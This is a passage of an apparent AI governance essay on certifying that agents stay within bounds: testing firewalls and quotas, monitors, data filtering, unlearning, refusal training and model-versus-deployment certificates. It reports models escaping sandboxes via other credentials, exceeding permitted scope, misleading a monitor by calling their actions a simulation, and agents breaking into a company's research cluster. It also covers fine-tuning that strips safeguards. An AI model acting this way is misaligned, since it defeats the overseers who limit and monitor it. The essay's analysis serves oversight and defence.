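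| Payment cap | A payment that takes the month's total above £10,000 | A payment that keeps it below | The limit held by the bank |
| Compute quota | A request after the quota runs out | A request before then | The quota on the provider's account |

The third column prevents a common mistake. If the test machine has no working network connection, every forbidden connection fails and the firewall appears to work perfectly. A refusal is good evidence only if a permitted action succeeds from the same place at about the same time.

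The tester has to work from inside the agent's environment and with the agent's identity, because a refusal on an administrator's laptop may come from a different firewall. Given how Mythos 5 got online, the tester should also try every other credential the agent can reach, as well as every permitted server that might forward a request.

Some of these tests will carry out actions that should have been blocked, so the target must be harmless. The firm should own the outside server, and the record the agent tries to delete should be a dummy. A bank's test service can replace the real one if somebody also confirms that the real account has the same limit.

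Anthropic's guidance also has the model under test look for weaknesses. The model first reads the configuration, then tries to get out, and must stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should run this test under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It can find flaws that don't appear in any list of settings. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that this model didn't find a way out in the time it had.

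The tester should also check that the assigned task is possible. In three of the four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to someone else's systems. Even a seemingly minor fault, such as an offline test machine, can lead a persistent agent to try other systems.

### Comparing live settings with declared ones

Tests cover only the actions somebody thought to try, so the developer should also read every relevant setting from the running system and compare it with the settings declared in the filing. Reading the configuration file isn't enough, because an administrator may have changed a rule by hand since the file was last applied. Permissions need particular care, because a token may gain some through a group or shared role that its own policy doesn't mention.

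Any difference should block the launch until someone explains it. The American government already does roughly this for its own cloud services. CISA's *BOD 25-01* requires federal civilian agencies to apply a set of secure settings and begin continuous monitoring before they authorise a new tenant (an organisation's own area within a shared cloud service). Officials may accept deviations for operational reasons. A regulator judging a bounded-operation filing could allow deviations too, but should insist on seeing each one and the name of whoever accepted it.

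Comparing live settings with declared ones cannot show whether the declared settings were wise. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the live settings would have matched the declared ones even though the declared ones allowed too much.

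### Alerting on unexpected connections

Settings can change an hour after a test, so a monitor at the gateway should compare each connection with the declared list. If a connection isn't on the list, the monitor should stop the run and call a person. The developer can test the alarm by deliberately making a forbidden connection and timing how long the system takes to stop. The filing should include that time for the same reason it should include the lag on a spending cap.

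The alarm should depend on the network record rather than on the agent's explanation of its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor as well. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably, though it built them after learning of the incidents.

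Reviewers also have to take the alerts seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person read a sample of those reasons.

### Having someone else repeat the check

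In the earlier calculation, each of the 40 settings had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which gave an 18% chance of at least one error. Testing that catches 90% of wrong settings reduces these chances to 0.05% and about 2%. A second check that is equally good and fully independent reduces the chance of at least one error to about 0.2%. If the second tester reruns the first one's script, the check will miss the same errors and the chance will stay near 2%.

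To be independent, the second tester should therefore start from the legal requirement and write new tests without seeing the first list. Having a different employer is not enough. Anthropic and Irregular were separate companies, but neither validated every route to the internet before the evaluations began. A contract between a developer and its supplier should name one person who must run the test and another who must repeat it.

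The record of each check should give the date, the software versions, the action attempted, and the expected and actual results. For a short evaluation, the developer can repeat all the checks before each run. A deployment that operates for months needs checks that continue after approval, in a form the regulator can inspect.

When a check fails, the developer has to correct the setting, establish when the fault began, and search everything the system did from then on. This is possible only if the logs still exist. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have had no record of its January incident by the time anyone looked for it in August.

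## Building bounds into the model itself

An intrinsic bound doesn't depend on a firewall rule that someone could mistype or a quota that an administrator could raise, and it is present in every copy of the model. The developer still has to show that the bound exists, and the standard should be the same as for a firewall. The developer should state what the model cannot do, have someone try hard to make the model do it, and state what would remove the bound.

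Developers can build bounds into a model in four main ways. They can restrict the form of its output, leave dangerous material out of its training data, remove knowledge after training, or train it to refuse some requests and keep to its task.

### Restricting what the model can output

A neural network's last layer fixes the form of its answers. A model that checks scans for cancer might output only two scores, one for "tumour" and one for "no tumour", and no image will make it produce a sentence or a line of code. AlphaFold is limited to protein structures in much the same way. A regulator can confirm such a bound by reading the model's design, and the bound holds for every input, including inputs designed to defeat it.

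The firm with the supplier agent could apply this kind of bound by replacing its language model, which writes its own requests to the bank, with a model that reads an invoice and gives one of four answers: pay, hold, query or reject. Each answer carries at most two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2), while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can put more than 16 bits into each token. Two bits per invoice leave almost no room for a working exploit or a persuasive email, but the model also can't explain its decision or write to a supplier about a missing order number.

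Restricting a model's possible answers does not ensure that it gives the right one, since a model that can only output "pay" or "hold" can still pay a fraudulent invoice. But a small set of possible answers makes errors easier to measure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a comparison of two methods for measuring errors in networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions. An exact method took hours to calculate how often small changes to the input would produce a wrong answer. A sampling method came within 1% of the exact figures in under 16 minutes. The exact method timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks, so it is impractical for a modern language model.

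Many products restrict a general model with a separate program that checks its text and blocks some of it. Copying the weights does not copy that program, so it is an external limit even if the developer sells it as part of the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The bound that separates the two products is therefore outside the weights.

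Even a genuine output restriction holds only until someone modifies the model. Someone who has the weights can replace the last layer with one that writes text and train the result. The remaining layers would help little if the network learned only from medical scans, but they may help a great deal if it started as a general model, so the restriction is much stronger when the training data was also narrow.

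### Leaving material out of the training data

In Andrea Miotti's chemistry example, a developer guarantees that a general model never saw any chemistry. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. They aimed to keep out a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because researchers can test the stand-in safely.

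The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. The milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

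The standard test of what the models knew, WMDP-Bio, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

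The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. Safeguards from earlier research had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" to the end of the attack, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This does not establish that none of the knowledge came back, or that the models would resist a longer attack.

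The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which comes to about $85 at $2.50 per chip-hour, the price the TasteVal researchers used for a slightly older chip. The extra text amounted to about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. A well-funded group could afford a far larger attack, so a developer should not write "the model cannot learn this" in a filing. The evidence supports a claim like "after this many steps on this much text, the model still scored below this level". A regulator can check such a claim by repeating the attack or running a bigger one.

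Filtering has another weakness that matters more for agents. A model that never learned a fact can still use it after looking it up. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same material without the model, so the extra danger may be small. That is a fair answer if the threat is a person with bad intentions, but it is less reassuring if the threat is an agent that decides by itself what to look up. Filtering is a bound on such an agent only while network isolation keeps the missing material out of reach.

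A company that runs its own model can use this weakness by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can open, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Access to the knowledge would then require restricted credentials, and an administrator could withdraw the knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Filtering did much less to remove a practical skill from a large commercial model. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. During development, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in both mid-training, which follows the main training run, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the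 security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
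|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training had added to its score, about a sixth. This makes them close to worthless as a bound on hacking. Maier credits Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which is more than most developers have offered. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they had removed or how well it worked.

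Two differences probably explain why filtering worked so much better in the biology experiments. The first is timing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3 and filtered only the later stages, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The second is the subject. A fact about a virus appears in a limited number of documents, and a model trained on none of them won't learn it. Exploiting a flaw takes skill at reading code, guessing how a program fails, and trying again, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Removing that skill would mean removing much of what customers pay for. Mateusz's example of a software-writing agent that must be unable to plant a backdoor has the same problem.

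ControlAI's draft bill includes a duty to filter training data, which Moonshot's records of its filtering might satisfy. But K3.1 Pro would clearly fail under a law that required the model to be unable to hack.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, which researchers call unlearning. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It trains small additions to several layers to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text. On dangerous text, the additions should turn the activations at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use them.

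O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data and compared it with their models trained on filtered data. As long as the weights were unchanged, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the questions included answer options and slightly worse when they didn't. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking could resist the open-book test, because circuit breaking interferes with dangerous text even when somebody supplies it.

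The researchers then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no special connection to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. So a company could accidentally destroy an unlearning safeguard, for example by training the model on the company's invoices, and see no sign of it in the model's everyday work.

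Fine-tuning can do this because it is more training. A program shows the model some examples, measures its error on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Anyone who holds the weights can change any of them. The adjustment that hid the knowledge was also small. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that fine-tuning typically leaves the underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. If the developer filtered the data from the start, the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

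Combining the methods helped against several attacks, but every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it a passage containing the answer. They also trained models on false biology, hoping that false facts would be harder to correct than missing facts would be to learn. This often raised the filtered models' test scores instead, perhaps because the models still learned enough biological vocabulary from the false documents to guess better.

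### Training the model to refuse or stay in scope

A developer can leave the ability in place and train the model not to use it. The developer rewards the model for declining forbidden requests and staying within its task, which adjusts the model's weights to make unwanted behaviour less likely. Nearly every commercial model has had some training of this kind.

The gains can be large. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, a sister model, was 3.3%. Mythos 5 also exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment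 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The twelvefold improvement is a good reason to prefer the newer model, but a firewall that let through 3.1% of forbidden connections would be unacceptable. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach would pass 50% after 23 runs and reach 96% after 100. The real rate may be far lower, because ordinary work should give a model fewer opportunities for a breach than a sandbox with deliberate holes in it. It could also be higher in some untested setting, and models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

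Whether good behaviour carries over to new settings depends partly on how the developer taught it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour, it did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

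So alignment training can generalise, but developers cannot yet count on it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Given the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, a regulator should treat a score on a test that resembles the training cases as weak evidence. Someone other than the developer should write the test scenarios, and the developer should not see them beforehand.

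Refusals can also depend on a request's wording. Levy and Perl cite 2025 research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in syntax. Some models rarely refuse at all. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

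Anthropic's own safety case relies on sandboxing, monitoring, and security for the weights as well as on trained behaviour. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", but one of the supporting claims is that the training processes were only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. If the company that trained the model needs external limits to make its argument, a deployer who knows much less about the training can hardly do without them.

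### Certifying a failure rate

A tendency could still satisfy a bounded-operation requirement if the law stated how rare a failure had to be and the developer could prove that its system met that standard. Levy and Perl proposed such a scheme in April 2026. The regulator sets in advance the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs over which it must hold, ε. Levy and Perl want the regulator to choose δ openly, because no engineering calculation can settle how much risk the public should accept. They base the scheme on aviation, which allows a safety-critical function such as flight control at most one failure per billion hours.

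The developer then takes four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of inputs that the model handles correctly.
2. Alter each one many times within ε, for instance by adding glare to a photograph, and record the highest score the model gives to a wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, and calculate from it how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Average the results over the sample and add a margin for sampling error.

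The system passes if the total is at most δ. The procedure needs no access to the weights, so an outside body can repeat it.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which determines how much testing the developer has to do. To be within a margin t of the true rate, with a chance α of being wrong, the developer needs a sample of

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

Suppose the regulator allows the supplier agent's model to misread 1% of invoices, and the firm wants a margin of half a percentage point with 99% confidence. It needs about 92,000 invoices, which a large firm might have. For a margin of one in a billion, it would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Levy and Perl still use the aviation figure in their worked example of an automatic emergency brake. The example illustrates the procedure and does not certify a real vehicle. With this inequality, no realistic amount of testing could certify a system at that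 level. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may fail systems that are safe enough.

Language models create another problem at the third step. When researchers imitate typing errors by changing single characters, the scores often do not follow a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value in two cases where researchers could count every possibility. Because this accuracy does not amount to a proof, Levy and Perl suggest redefining ε, for example to cover changes in wording instead of spelling. That would make the certificate valid again, but it would not cover the typing errors that real invoices contain.

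Even a flawless certificate applies only inside ε. If the firm certifies its model on typed English invoices, the certificate doesn't cover a photographed invoice in Polish. Something has to recognise that the invoice is out of range and send it to a clerk. Levy and Perl assign this job to a monitor that runs alongside the model and switches the system to a safe fallback, which in a car might mean slowing to a stop. A proven failure rate for the model therefore still depends on an external limit, the monitor, which the firm can misconfigure like any other.

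The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks either. It measures how often random variation causes a failure, but a fraudster designs invoices to cause one. Once the fraudster finds an invoice that succeeds, the same trick may work every time, however low the average failure rate. The developer also has to repeat the measurement after any material change to the model or the range of inputs.

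### What a developer can demonstrate today

Whether an intrinsic bound can support a legal showing depends on what the developer claims in the filing. The evidence supports the claims in the middle column of this table, but not those in the right column.

| Intrinsic bound | Claim a developer can demonstrate | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Every output of this model has this form | The outputs are correct, or a modified copy would have the same limit |
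| Filtered training data | The model lacks these facts, and a stated amount of further training did not restore them beyond a stated level | The model lacks a skill, such as hacking, that ordinary data also teaches |
| Knowledge removed after training | The unmodified model does badly on this test | The knowledge is gone |
| Training to refuse or stay in scope | The model failed at this rate in these tests | The model will not do this |

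Of the four methods, only restricted output gives a bound in the strict sense, and it suits narrow systems. Filtering can give a strong, testable result for factual knowledge if the developer filters the training data from the start and the deployed system has no other source for the missing facts. Unlearning and trained refusal make unwanted behavior less likely. A regulator can reasonably ask for both, but neither shows that a model is unable to do something.

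The supplier agent runs on a general language model that its owner did not train. The firm cannot filter the training data of a model that is already trained, and restricting the model's output to four answers would remove most of its value. The firm can choose a model with a low failure rate in tests that somebody else designed. It still has to rely on the bank's credentials to support a claim that the agent cannot add a supplier.

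## Choosing whether to certify the model or the deployment

The bank's credentials stop the supplier agent from adding a supplier only at the firm that set them up. If another company gives the same model an administrator's password to its accounts, that deployment can add any supplier. Because the limits belong to one deployment rather than to the model, a regulator who approves "the system" has to decide whether the approval covers the model weights, a particular deployment, or the two together.

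### Who controls the limits

Whoever runs the weights decides which limits apply to them. A developer that hosts its model can enforce a quota, filter outputs or cut a customer off, because customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement with the Pentagon. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI does not install the models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones) and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. Even a developer that hosts the model cannot enforce every limit. The developer of the supplier agent's model could cap its tokens, but only the firm and its bank can cap its payments.

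A deployer that hosts the model under contract takes over most of these controls. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had good reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* explains that the label is meant to guard against sabotage of national security systems. In a bounded-operation filing, the same facts would weaken the developer's case, because it cannot show that limits are in place on a deployment it cannot see. The developer could submit tests from before the handover, but the Pentagon would have to prove that the limits are in place afterward.

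The host is often a third company. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models from many developers, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that those developers cannot access the accounts where their models run. A customer building an agent on Bedrock would need evidence from AWS about the hosting, from the developer about the training, and from its own staff about the agent's credentials. Hosts may also add controls. Ansari found that Google's Vertex AI platform keeps prompts and responses from certain Claude models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's retention rules.

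Anyone who downloads published weights chooses the limits and may choose none. The same is true of anyone who steals unpublished weights, although the developer's external limits can make theft harder.

A limit on outgoing traffic can make it much slower to steal a model's weights. The published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to a report on a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a compressed file of that size out of a data centre in about three hours. At ten megabits per second, it would take 13 days, which gives a monitor much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the file onto a hard drive.

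Each additional host is also another place where someone could steal the weights. Suppose each host has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 hosts, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 40%. A regulator who certifies deployments one at a time could find each one acceptable without ever assessing the combined risk.

### Twenty controls on running models

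Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy describes the tools that the party running a model can use to restrict it or prove what it is doing. Monitoring produces records of use, verification gives outsiders reason to trust those records, and enforcement restricts the system.

| Group | Commercial basis already in production | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens per request; counting reasoning and cached tokens; tracking which region served a request; identifying accounts and tracing requests | Classifying work by which parts of the model activate (near-term); measuring power and cost per request (speculative) |
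| Verification | Signing tool calls and agent records; reporting capability tests; logging retrieved sources; exposing the model's reasoning | Attestation from secure hardware (near-term); mathematical proof of which computation produced an output (needs research); a hardware-backed certificate for each output (needs research) |
| Enforcement | Licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting where the model runs; limiting request rates; gating actions; sandboxing tools; switching a deployment off | |

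Ansari rated the mechanisms using academic papers and May 2026 product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reviewed Amazon's documentation less closely. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years away, and "needs research" means five to ten. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, giving the same rating on five and a rating one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

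The fifteen items in the middle column are available, but not necessarily good enough for a regulator. For instance, providers report the results of capability tests, but none signs them in a way that would reveal tampering. Items can also become unavailable. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November.

Ansari then rated how well each mechanism would stop the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Each of these adversaries is considered at low, medium and high capability, which gives twelve cases per mechanism and 240 ratings in all. Of these, 86 are "not applicable" because, for example, a rate limit on requests does not affect what a developer did during training. Only 38 of the remaining 154 are "adequate". Ansari judged the controls from documents, and nobody tested them by attacking them.

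The mechanisms work best against users. Of the twenty, thirteen are adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against one of high capability. Against deployers, the corresponding numbers are nine, two and none. A highly capable deployer, such as a state, defeats seventeen of the mechanisms because it can run the model on its own machines, away from the platform whose quotas and filters they depend on. The other three, secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits, remain partly effective. The argument for rate limits is weak, though. Ansari reasons that even this deployer must cross a commercial platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips of its own does not have to.

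That result counts against relying on external limits, but Ansari's finding about fine-tuning counts in their favour. Someone who can change the weights can remove a trained refusal, but a separate filter, an external sandbox or an account-level quota can stay in place unless that person also controls the platform. Ansari's scores partly obscure this advantage because they mark sandboxing as inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner, on the grounds that some sandboxes depend on the model's cooperation. Ansari acknowledged that a reader who credits the external parts would rate sandboxing higher.

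The findings are compatible because both depend on who controls the platform. A host's limits still apply when a customer fine-tunes a model on the host's servers, but not if the customer moves the modified weights to its own hardware. A regulator assessing an external limit should therefore ask who could move the model to another machine, and whether they have any reason to.

### Measuring the system and losing the copy

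*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the main reason not to certify the weights alone. Powerful systems combine several models with scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and runs it through a task. The capabilities and risks of these systems increasingly come from the scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them.

The amount of computation used to train a model can be a poor guide to its abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model, almost certainly fell outside a vetoed Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Yet o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics. Testing a model without tools and with little computing time per answer could also miss much of what a deployment can do.

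Supporters of model certification reply that a copy of the model outside the certified environment has no bound. Their reply is stronger because the model's capabilities depend on its scaffolding, and whoever holds the copy can add better tools and more computing power. A regulator can test the scaffolding used in one deployment, but to certify the weights for use anywhere, it would have to anticipate the best scaffolding anyone might build.

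So the deployment is the better thing to measure, but measuring it provides little information about copies elsewhere. This limitation matters more when copies can get out easily. Somebody would have to steal the weights to copy a model that only its developer hosts, while copies of a published model normally run outside the certified environment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover the company instead, for example once its annual spending on AI research passes some amount. This would suit risks that no single model or deployment contains, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing model weights. Covering the company would not show that the supplier agent stays within its bounds, and the firm using that agent is not a large AI developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose replacing every rule on models and uses with their approach.

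### What each certificate would cover

Certifying the model takes a single assessment, which covers every unmodified copy in any number of deployments. This works well for a narrow model like AlphaFold. For a general-purpose agent, the developer can certify little beyond which facts the model lacks and its measured failure rates, and the regulator has to ignore the quotas and credentials that do most to limit what the agent can do.

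Certifying the deployment takes external limits into account and lets the assessor test the system with the tools it will use. But every deployment needs its own assessment. If the certificate does not name a model, the deployer can put a more capable one behind the same firewall. The new model would be able to do more work within the same quota, and it might find a way out that the old one missed.

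Certifying a named pair of one model version and one environment closes that gap. The certificate identifies both, including the environment's tools, credentials, quotas and software, and it lapses when either changes. A hash, which is a short string calculated from the weights file, can identify the version because any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. The developer vouches for the model and the deployer for the environment, so neither has to vouch for something it does not control.

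Certifying the model and deployment as a pair also deals sensibly with fine-tuning. The bank's £10,000 limit still holds after the firm retrains the agent on its own invoices. But the sandbox tests used the old weights, and the retrained model may behave differently when a connection fails. Under a paired certificate, the firm has to repeat those tests even though every external limit is intact.

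| Event | Model certificate | Deployment certificate with no named model | Paired certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer gives the agent a new payment tool | Stays valid | Lapses | Lapses |
| The deployer switches to a newer model | Does not cover the new model | Stays valid | Lapses |
| Another firm runs the same weights without limits | Covers that use too | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
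| A thief retrains a stolen copy | Does not cover the retrained copy | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |

The obvious drawback of a paired certificate is that it would lapse often. According to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. A firm that upgraded all 200 of its deployments at once would have lost 200 certificates in under three months. Staying on the old version would only postpone the loss, because providers retire old models, usually with notice.

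Regulators could reduce the cost by reusing evidence. An assessor might test the new model once, keep the existing evidence about the bank's permissions, and repeat only the tests that depend on both the model and the permissions, such as attempts to escape the sandbox. If all 200 deployments share a template, one set of those tests might cover most of them, as long as somebody confirms that the deployments still match the template.

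It is also hard to prove which model is running. A firm that uses a hosted model does not have the model file, so it cannot calculate the file's hash and has to trust the provider's version name. Secure hardware could supply signed evidence, and Ansari notes that Google and Amazon already sell the underlying technology. None of the four providers offered it through its ordinary model service in May 2026. Until they do, a paired certificate for a hosted model depends partly on trusting the provider, and the regulator needs some power to inspect the provider as well as the deployer.

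### Published weights

An honest deployer can obtain a paired certificate more easily with published weights than with a hosted model, because it has the file and can calculate the hash itself. But others will never apply for a certificate, and the developer cannot offer external limits on their copies as evidence. Further training can also undo most of the bounds inside the model. If the law requires the developer to show that its model stays bounded wherever it runs, the developer probably cannot lawfully publish a capable general-purpose model. If each deployer bears the duty instead, publication is lawful, but the duty is hard to enforce.

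How much this matters depends partly on how good published models are. Raschka compared them with closed models on an index that scores models from different years on one scale, matching each published model to the earliest public closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the published models with 337 points, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American published model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

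Other measures give a longer delay than Kimi's. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best published model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These comparisons all exclude anything the closed laboratories have built but not released.

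A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company hosting the model could detect such work and close the user's account, but it could do neither if the user ran a private copy.

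These gaps limit what a regulator achieves by confining a closed model because of its hacking ability. If the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability in about half a year. The delay still gives software makers time to find and repair flaws. Limits against accidents keep their value even after similar models become available. The bank's cap on the supplier agent prevents the same loss whether or not strangers have an equally good model.

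The largest published models need so much hardware that cloud providers could also enforce external limits. 问舟 points out that a single machine with consumer graphics cards can hardly run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even the compressed weights would fill at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and renting those chips would cost about $45 an hour at the price in TasteVal. Many users would have to rent them, and a cloud provider could check their identity or impose a quota. These measures would not stop anyone who owns enough hardware or runs a smaller model on a laptop.

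Such a model can be assessed under its developer's control only until its weights are published. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it offered the model through its own apps and programming interface and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). For about a week and a half, Moonshot could have imposed limits or withdrawn the model. Maier observed at the time that nobody outside the company could yet check its figures. A law could require developers to give the regulator the weights during such an interval and make publication depend on the regulator's assessment. The regulator would have to assume that some users will retrain the model and add tools.

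### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer that uses its own model internally holds the weights, writes the permissions and runs the servers, so it can supply all the evidence for a paired certificate. But no outside deployer is there to notice a mistake or insist on a safeguard. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, where they may have fewer safeguards and more access, and may do valuable work such as automating AI research.

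Existing law leaves much internal use of AI unregulated. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most obligations begin when a company releases a system externally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards that also cover risky uses out of public view. The European Union may be a partial exception. Ansari cites research concluding that the AI Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties apply while such a system is running.

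An internal agent may also be able to change the environment that the certificate describes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* considers a system that can call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. No single check of inputs, outputs or periodic records would catch the combined risk. This danger is real, as OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research cluster in July.

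A paired certificate for internal use should therefore not allow the agent to change the firewall, the credential service or the monitoring. Somebody outside the research team should control changes to them, since researchers facing a deadline have a reason to loosen a quota. If the agent trains or modifies another model, the result is a new version that needs its own certificate before it runs, even if only the company will use it.

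## Controlling new tools and data connections after approval

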